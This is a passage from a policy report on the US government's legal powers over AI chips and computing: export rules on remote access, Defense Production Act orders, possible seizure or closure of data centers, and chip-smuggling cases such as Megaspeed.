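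Critics can argue that this is still a tax on exports, because the duty spares chips that stay in the country and falls on those passing through to China. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to allow even a general tax that applied to exports in transit, and in 1998 it held that the government can charge exporters for services only if the charge fairly matches what they use. The duty, a quarter of a chip's price, bears no relation to the cost of testing the chip. The government can reply that Congress has long allowed duties on imports and that this one applies when the chip arrives from Taiwan, before anyone exports it from a state. The tariff probably has a better chance in court than the H20 deal would have had, though a judge who looked at its effect might see little difference between them.

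Whichever side is right, under the arrangement the government collects money on private companies' sales, at a rate the president chose, in exchange for lifting a restriction that his own agency had imposed. Presidents did not get this from enriched uranium, which the AEC charged for because it owned the plants and did the work.

### The rule of November 2026

Ten months after opening the way for H200 sales to China, the administration restricted Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had changed the official term.

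Anyone sending a covered chip or server to a foreign country, or transferring one there, now needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) in total. Restricted companies are those based in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a license.

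BIS counts the computing power that the restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. A provider with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without passing the threshold. It could not rent them 400 at each of two "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, because the 800 chips together come to about 12.6 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

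The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants a license when a data center's non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Read literally, this could apply to an AI developer that runs its models in foreign data centers and has large Chinese business customers.

Suppliers must look into all this before they ship. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. It must find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether it checks who owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a license. Jones Day's *United States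 Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes this as a shift towards licensing based on the services companies provide with their equipment.

Existing operators have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator that relies on the exemption for recommender systems must report to BIS, and the system may not generate new content.

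BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control on chips sent "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. It now maintains that the control always covered chips sent to someone else's data center if a Chinese company had bought them or was using more than half of the computing power remotely. It told companies that had broken the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past deals "significant but contestable", and a company that had relied on a narrower reading could face enforcement over contracts it thought were legal.

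The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to the National Law Review (2026). To use the exemption for buyers with an American parent, the supplier must file a monthly report listing the parties, the products, the quantities and their TPP. But WilmerHale finds no exemption for American companies in the remote-access part. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese customers.

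The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. This makes access to chips and access to the American market part of the same negotiation.

The last set of changes deals with foundries, which make chips that other companies design. BIS already presumed that an advanced processor was meant for a data center unless the foundry could show otherwise. It has now removed some of the ways to do so when the designer is in a restricted country or has a parent company there. Designers from outside a group of favored countries can no longer qualify for the easier "authorized" status. Israel is outside that group, so its chip designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland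 & Knight.

Law firms disagree about whether the rule also added the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight list it as a new license destination, with an exception for approved buyers, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists only the other five. The Federal Register's summary and its explanation of the new destinations also name only those five. The UAE requirement predates the rule. Baker McKenzie and Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* both report that when BIS upgraded the country in July, it kept a license requirement for chips going there and exempted approved entities. The November rule returned to a system based on country groups, and the UAE had left the relevant group, so BIS probably had to name it to keep the existing requirement. That would explain why Holland & Knight listed it as new.

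### Is renting a chip an export?

For years BIS had told companies that providing computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology, the same three categories ECRA uses to define the items the president can control. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy, and cloud providers such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials have investigated, became a concern in Washington.

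BIS seemed to think that closing this gap required a new law. According to WilmerHale, the agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access through cloud computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

In the rule, BIS bases its authority on the chips instead of the service. The chips are goods exported under American jurisdiction, and BIS has long made licenses depend on how the buyer will use an item. This argument is solid for chips that have not yet shipped. A seller who knows that a chip will serve a Chinese military laboratory already needs a license, and extending that requirement to a seller who knows that the chip will serve a Chinese company over the internet is a small step.

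The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chip never moves and the operator took no part in importing it. ECRA supports this reading, because it defines a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or the end user. Opponents can answer that the operator still owns and runs the chip after a new customer logs in, and that BIS had treated renting as outside its rules for 17 years. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

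The 90-day demand is the hardest part to defend. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the license would lift. If renting to a Chinese company was legal when the operator signed the contract and no one has transferred anything since, it is unclear what the operator would be violating. BIS may still get operators to comply, because the penalty is the loss of new chips, and BIS has clear authority to refuse licenses for those.

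### What could stop a president

Courts have little room to intervene before BIS acts against someone. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA ruled out ordinary review of the agency's decision. Esquel could argue only that officials had plainly exceeded the statute, and the court thought the company would probably lose. Under a different law, a judge in 2021 blocked the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, because ordinary review applied to that list and the department's evidence was weak.

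The November rule is more open to challenge than Esquel's listing, since the dispute is about whether the statute covers rented computing. The Supreme Court showed in February 2026 that it will limit a president's claims under trade statutes, when it held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize his tariffs. Companies can also raise the question if the government prosecutes them, because criminal charges still carry the right to a jury trial and the usual appeals. But a cloud company that depends on Nvidia's next generation of chips would take a large risk by breaking the rule to test it. A foreign operator with no plans to buy more chips has the least to lose and may also be the hardest to punish.

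Congress can change the law, and several members have tried. In late 2025 the Senate put a provision into its annual defense bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported AI chips to have location verification. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to review and block sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

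The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows from the law on arms sales, which also lets Congress block a sale by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Congressional review would still force an administration to explain a sale publicly and would give opponents time to organize. ECRA provides no such review for individual chip licenses.

Other agencies are a more immediate obstacle. State, Defense and Energy can contest a license that Commerce wants to grant, and officials who lose at one level can appeal to the next. The November rule shows a sharper conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release attributed the rule to Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale read as a sign of a split over whether to issue it. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules, so Commerce was probably reluctant,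 although the press release gives no reasons. ECRA doesn't name Treasury among the departments to be consulted and includes it only as one of the other agencies.

The conflict here produced a stricter policy than Commerce seems to have wanted. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the license list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, a White House official who does not need Senate confirmation. An administration can therefore extend the restrictions to another country without involving any department except Commerce.

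## Data centers and cloud companies inside the United States: what the executive can order

About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and export law doesn't apply to chips that American companies buy and run there. To direct that computing, a president would have to use other laws, most of which Congress wrote with steel mills, refineries or telephone lines in mind. He would also have to know which company to order, because the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them.

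### Owners and tenants

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their joint share of the world's AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Some of their chips are in other countries, but the figure can still be used to estimate their minimum share of the compute inside the United States. Only about 18 percent of the world total is outside both the United States and China, so if the five companies own almost nothing in China, they hold at most 18 of their 71 percentage points abroad. At least 53 points are then in the United States, which is about 74 percent of the American total. Both inputs are estimates, but they suggest an order to five companies could cover nearly three quarters of the country's AI compute, and possibly more.

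Stopping one AI developer could take even fewer orders. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A president could cripple either company through orders to two or three of its suppliers. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, owns computing and also rents it out. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site.

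An order to every large owner would affect much more than leading AI models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-funded developers together, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and videos, support search engines or serve ordinary cloud customers. Some large sites belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans, so closing one could hurt lenders who have nothing to do with AI.

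### The largest sites

In November 2026, the largest AI data center Epoch AI tracked was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. The table lists the three largest working sites and the five largest planned ones from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

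| Site | State | Power now (MW) | Planned power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | Outside the top five | |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Outside the top three | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Outside the top three | 1,750 | 2028 |
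| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | Outside the top three | 1,632 | 2028 |

Epoch bases its estimates partly on permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 could therefore be in the wrong order.

No single site holds much of the world's compute. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or 3.5 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. According to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*, all the sites in its data together held only about 26 percent of the world's capacity in March 2026, though the missing sites are probably smaller. The largest site's share may be rising, because Epoch AI finds that its computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is more than threefold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for total new capacity.

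### Priorities and allocations

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It gives the president two main powers over private production. Under the priorities power, the government can place a "rated" order, which a company must accept if it can fill it and must deliver ahead of its other customers' orders. The Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of these a year, mostly for routine supplies. BIS, which also licenses chip exports, writes and enforces the main regulations.

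The allocations power is broader. The president can decide how "materials, services, and facilities" are distributed if he thinks it necessary for national defense, and on its face that phrase covers AI chips, cloud computing and data centers. The BIS regulations provide for three kinds of order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, a directive makes it do or stop doing something, and an allotment caps how much of something may go to a particular use.

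According to Lawfare, the law professor and former military appeals judge James Baker has documented that presidents have barely used the Defense Production Act's allocations power since the Korean War. A recent use of the Act suggests that the current administration is willing to stretch it. *Trump Invokes Defence Act for Critical Minerals Control* (IANS, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Trump authorized the Commerce Department to restrict exports of critical minerals recovered from old products.

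The Act also limits the power. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise get what it needs without causing serious hardship in that market. AI chips might pass this test, since memory makers have sold out. BIS regulations also forbid rationing to retail customers, but BIS could rewrite them. H.R. 7688, a 2026 House bill, would limit such control to a year, plus 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that he needed the extension.

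Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. It let the Act lapse from October to November 2025, then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The administration seems to have treated the Act as available after September 30, 2026. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), published in late October, describes a finding on oil refining made under the Act, and in November officials reportedly discussed using the Act against Nvidia.

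Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials considered threatening to use the Act to make the board take him back (described in Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). An unnamed official said the government could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would cut its profits. The Pentagon said the conversations "never happened". Trump said he had persuaded the board himself, and Huang returned 11 days after he resigned.

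If the report is accurate, officials wanted to use production orders to influence a company's choice of chief executive. A court would probably find that a poor fit with the Act, because the government would have to show that it needed the chips. But Nvidia's board would have had to decide whether to resist before any court ruled, with billions of dollars of sales at risk.

A rated order to Nvidia could put the Pentagon first in line for finished chips, but it wouldn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so it couldn't increase the number made. The military would also need somewhere to put the chips. A tenth of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, for example, is about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, which would need about 3,400 megawatts at New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing. That is more than the three largest sites can draw together. Newer chips use less power for the same work, perhaps half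 as much, but that would still be roughly the capacity of Colossus 2 and Abilene combined. A government that wanted to use the chips soon would also have to take space in commercial data centers.

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same Act in a dispute over military use of its model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, whether the government could legally use the Act this way depends on what it demands. By the end of that week, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, a step that Lawfare considered beyond the statute. The dispute wasn't about chips, but such a label could affect access to them. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of computing, are both military contractors, and a rule against contractors dealing with a developer could cut it off from its data centers without any order to close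 them.

### Making companies report

The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster that size would need 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision used. In September 2024 BIS proposed making these reports quarterly and said it knew of no more than 15 companies that would have to file them.

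Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finalized the rule. This removed the only federal requirement to report large clusters in the United States. The November 2026 export rule requires suppliers to report monthly on the chips they send to certain countries under an exemption, so officials may have better records of American-owned chips in Malaysia than in Virginia.

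Critics of the 2023 order thought it stretched a law about military supply. Its defenders could reply that the government has to ask companies for information to judge what they can supply. No court settled the question. Demanding information is legally easier than rationing because companies lose little by answering. A later president could restore the requirement by signing a new order.

Without such records, a president would struggle to enforce any limit on training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size. They think it needs limits in the hardware, a way to trace chips and their users, and rules with legal force. Within the United States, the executive has only some of the legal rules and neither of the other two. They also want regulators to be able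 to change the threshold quickly, because better training methods would make any fixed number out of date. That is technically sensible, but it would let officials extend a pause to smaller developers without a new vote in Congress.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Presidents use it mainly for sanctions. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs, but it left the power to block transactions intact.

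This gives the president some control over foreign customers of American data centers. In January 2024 BIS proposed a customer-identity rule under the Act, following an order Trump signed in his first term. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. The Commerce Department could also have restricted particular accounts. BIS did not finish the rule under Biden. It would not have covered dangerous models that American companies trained for American customers.

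A president might claim that the Abilene data center is partly foreign property, because OpenAI's Stargate program is a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese company (Quartz, 2026). The argument would be much weaker if SoftBank's involvement posed no threat and the government's real complaint was about OpenAI. Even a valid order would normally freeze property rather than transfer it to the government. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

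An older law, the Communications Act of 1934, comes closer to letting the president close a site. As amended during the Second World War, it allows a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war to close facilities "for wire communication" or put them under government control. Data centers exchange a lot of data by wire, but their main business is computing, and Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph offices. A judge might rule that the law covers an internet exchange but not a building full of AI chips.

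### Seizing a data center

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

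Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Truman's action fell into the last group, because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

A president who seized a data center today would be in a similar position. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A judge could read that as Congress refusing the president this power. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that won't fill certain military orders, but it covers makers of "articles or materials", so it would probably apply to TSMC's factory in Arizona but not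 to a data center that rents out computing.

The president's best reply is the allocations power. He could leave Amazon in possession of a site and order it to give the Pentagon all of the site's capacity. If a court accepted that the Act covered cloud services, he would be acting with Congress's authorization, the strongest of Jackson's three positions. Amazon would answer that an order for all of the site's capacity amounted to seizure. A sudden attack could also change the outcome, because several justices in 1952, including some in the majority, accepted that a president may have more power in a grave emergency when Congress has provided no procedure.

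The government would have to pay fair compensation for property it took, and New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. The government would also need Amazon's staff, because soldiers could guard a data center but the engineers who know its software, cooling and network would have to keep it working. Truman's order similarly kept the steel executives in place to run their own mills.

### Tariffs, shares and a threatened tax

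The president could make new domestic computing more expensive, without affecting sites already in operation, by ending American data centers' exemption from the 25 percent chip tariff. If imported chips made up $20 billion of the cost of a site like New Carlisle, the tariff would add $5 billion. This would slow construction, but the rich companies that own most AI compute could bear the cost better than smaller rivals.

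Part ownership has given the executive limited control. In August 2025 the government took almost 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it money Congress had already set aside as grants. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel also makes few of the chips that leading AI developers use.

On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He mentioned a planned site in Finland but gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Only Congress can create a new tax, and he would have difficulty basing a charge on tariff law because a building in Finland isn't an import.

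Trump could instead use export licenses, by having the Commerce Secretary add Finland to the November rule's license list. BIS would also have to remove the exemption for American-owned companies, at least for Finland, because those are the companies he was threatening. Even an empty threat might keep some projects in the United States, since a company planning to spend billions abroad has reason to wait until the policy is clear.

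### Land, permits and electricity

The federal government has the most control over a data center when it owns the land. In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directing agencies to speed up reviews and make federal land available for large projects. The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge and Paducah, where the Atomic Energy Commission had built enrichment plants. As landlord, the government can require reports, reserve some of the computing capacity or keep a right to end the lease. It has no such terms at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 or Abilene, which are on private land.

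The executive branch can use permits mainly to delay a site. Some projects need federal approval to fill wetlands or to run power lines across public land, but states and counties issue most air permits and zoning approvals. The July 2025 order uses federal permits to encourage building. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that on November 19, 2026, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to shorten reviews for power plants and transmission lines and to make data centers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. If the House agrees, agencies will have fewer chances to hold up a project that a president dislikes.

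The government could gain some control over an operating data center through its electricity supply. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order temporary changes in how electricity is generated and delivered during an emergency. In January 2026, he used this authority during a winter storm to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. The law is meant to maintain the electricity supply, so a secretary who used it to cut off one company because of its AI work would need a real shortage and some reason to choose that company.

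### Governors

In August 2026 the governor of Texas, who had more influence over grid approvals for data centers than the president, paused them. Most of Texas has its own grid with few links to other states, so federal regulators have little authority over it. The governor appoints the commissioners who oversee it. A 2025 Texas law also lets the grid operator have large new users disconnected in an emergency before households lose power.

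A pause on approvals affects projects waiting to connect but not the chips already running at Abilene. Delay is still expensive for a developer that has ordered chips for a building with no power, because the chips lose value as newer ones arrive. The pause also came from a state that had welcomed data centers, and other governors have similar powers over their utility commissions or can at least influence them.

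Local opposition to data centers is growing. AP reported that anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect Democrats in the 2026 midterms who had promised tougher rules. Trump appealed to the communities: "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off." He can't order a county to approve a data center, and the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't make state officials carry out its programs. Congress could override some state rules, as it has for interstate gas pipelines, but it hasn't given the president a general power to do so for data centers.

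A single governor has limited leverage because companies can build elsewhere. The six largest working and planned sites are in six different states. A developer turned away in Texas can go to Louisiana or New Mexico, much as utilities turned away by the AEC in the 1970s went to Europe. States have more leverage over data centers that are already running, particularly through power prices and taxes, because companies can't easily move them.

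### Closing New Carlisle

If a president believed that a model being trained at New Carlisle was dangerous and ordered the site to stop, the most likely legal basis would be a directive under the Defense Production Act, issued through the Commerce Department. The order would be vulnerable because Congress passed the Act to increase the supply of things the military needs, and this order would shut down a supply. Government lawyers could argue that preventing a dangerous system from being built protects critical infrastructure, and that the Act counts such protection as part of national defense.

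Amazon would have to obey, since it owns and runs the site. The criminal penalty for refusing is small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but the government can also ask a judge to enforce the order. Losing future federal business would be a more serious risk for Amazon if it fought. Amazon would also have a strong reason to comply because the Act protects companies from damages for contracts they break by obeying, so it could switch off Anthropic's computing without owing Anthropic anything, at least while the order seemed valid.

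Anthropic would then have the most reason to sue. It could argue that the order exceeded the Defense Production Act or punished the company for its views. It would be in a better position than a company refused an export license, because the Act does not remove ordinary court review. Amazon could sue too. Indiana and the local county might sue over lost taxes, though a court might find the harm too indirect. Someone would probably ask for an emergency order blocking the government's order within days, and a judge would have to weigh secret evidence about the model against losses that are easy to measure.

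If the case took as long as *Youngstown*, the site would be idle for about eight weeks. Running at 30 percent of its theoretical peak, it could have done roughly 10^27 operations in that time, about twice as many as Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists as known. A $35 billion site written off over five years loses about $1 billion of value in eight weeks, though the buildings last longer than the chips. The closure would free more than 1,200 megawatts for the local grid if cooling adds 20 percent to power use, as Epoch assumes for Amazon.

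The closure might not end the danger, because Anthropic also rents from Google and SpaceX and could continue training there if it had a recent copy of the model. The president would need orders to those companies as well, and an order against the developer itself might be simpler. Stopping every developer from training such a model would mean rationing compute across the country. For that, the president would need the reports that the government stopped collecting in 2025, a threshold to separate training from ordinary use, and the cooperation of at least five large owners of compute, whose customers could sue.

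National rationing would have much higher economic costs. Quartz reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than 1 percent of American economic output, and planned to spend at least $600 billion in 2026. Lenders and suppliers would have to consider whether other sites might be next. Companies would have a new reason to build abroad, where the president was already threatening to tax them.

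Federal agencies would also lose computing power. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, so four of the five largest owners of AI compute also supply the military. Closing New Carlisle alone would leave most of that service intact, because ordinary cloud computing runs elsewhere. A broad order to stop using AI chips would need an exemption for the government's own work, and officials would have to decide which of their contractors' customers it covered.

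## Smuggling cases and rented computing: how much gets past the controls

Refusing to license chips for a foreign buyer gives a president leverage only if the buyer then has to do without them. Chinese companies have been able to get around a refusal by buying smuggled chips, which breaks American law, or by renting chips in another country, which was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rental supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If those shares are about right, the two together supply more than two fifths of the total.

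### Court cases

The largest American case became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged people who worked with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. They did not charge Supermicro in that indictment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, notes that prosecutors gave a figure for only part of what reached China, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. But prosecutors also say that the buyer couldn't have stored or used all the servers it bought, and that brokers sent most of them on. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion got to China.

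Prosecutors have proved much less. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exporting. The case covered at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they exported, or tried to export, between October 2024 and May 2025. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. Epoch's figures for two other cases imply a price of $25,000 per chip. At that price, the 1,776 chips would have cost about $44 million, so much of the $160 million of chips probably never reached China.

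| Case | What prosecutors claim | Epoch's count, in H100 equivalents | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro workers, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sent to a pass-through company | About 141,000 | Indictment |
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of exports, completed or attempted | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 older A100 chips exported, and later shipments that agents stopped | 126 | Charges against four people |
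| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Unlicensed exports through Southeast Asia | About 1,600 | Charges against two people |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore, February 2025 | $390 million of servers bought by deceiving suppliers | About 15,600 | Fraud charges against three people |

Epoch's full list of alleged diversion also includes Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and several smaller cases that journalists uncovered. The list totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of that, and no court had ruled on either case when Epoch published its study in April 2026. The chips in the Hao Global plea make up less than 1 percent of the total.

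In most of the cases, a company with no obvious link to China buys servers and says it will use them itself, and intermediaries then send them on to China. Selling the chips is legal in China, so American prosecutors have to concentrate on people who handle them before they arrive.

*AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), published by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists restricted American-designed hardware in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. The records date from July 2025 to January 2026 and come from institutions in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming. Peking University's health science center, for example, awarded a contract that included Nvidia networking equipment for a medical AI system. A contract doesn't prove delivery, but a public institution that names restricted equipment in a government document presumably expects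 to get it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, with at least 136,000 processors, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. IAEA inspectors would call the missing chips, roughly 50,000 or more than a third of the imports, material unaccounted for. They could be in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch allows for anything from none to all of them having gone to China.

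Published figures for Megaspeed's dealings differ by a factor of almost three, partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion comes from trade records. The Wall Street Journal's figure is about $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. Reuters found $13.3 billion of transactions in internal company records. The 110 entries in that total include advance payments, loans and changes to earlier contracts, and Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went through, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

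Some of the largest entries Reuters found in Megaspeed's records were for rented computing. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440, both under an agreement to supply computing power to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found nothing in the records showing that the hardware went to China, and none of these figures is an estimate of smuggled chips.

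American officials opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. Late that year, inspectors at a Malaysian site found servers that were supposed to be running still sealed in shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off (Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026).

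Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay, saying that it "had the pen", while President Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The trade truce with China may have been one reason, though Commerce has not explained the delay. Listing a company requires neither a vote in Congress nor a court order, so the executive could have acted much earlier on the same suspicions, and the control was loose partly because it chose not to.

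The listing covers seven companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion happened. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The Justice Department was criminally investigating Megaspeed but had not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

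Former National Security Council official Chris McGuire questioned how much listing Megaspeed would do, because BIS had left out a footnote that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS answered that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, so any gap would mostly affect weaker ones.

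Malaysia's trade ministry is also working with customs officers to find out whether any of the chips left the country. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips since July 2025, and the ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix one, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told Congress

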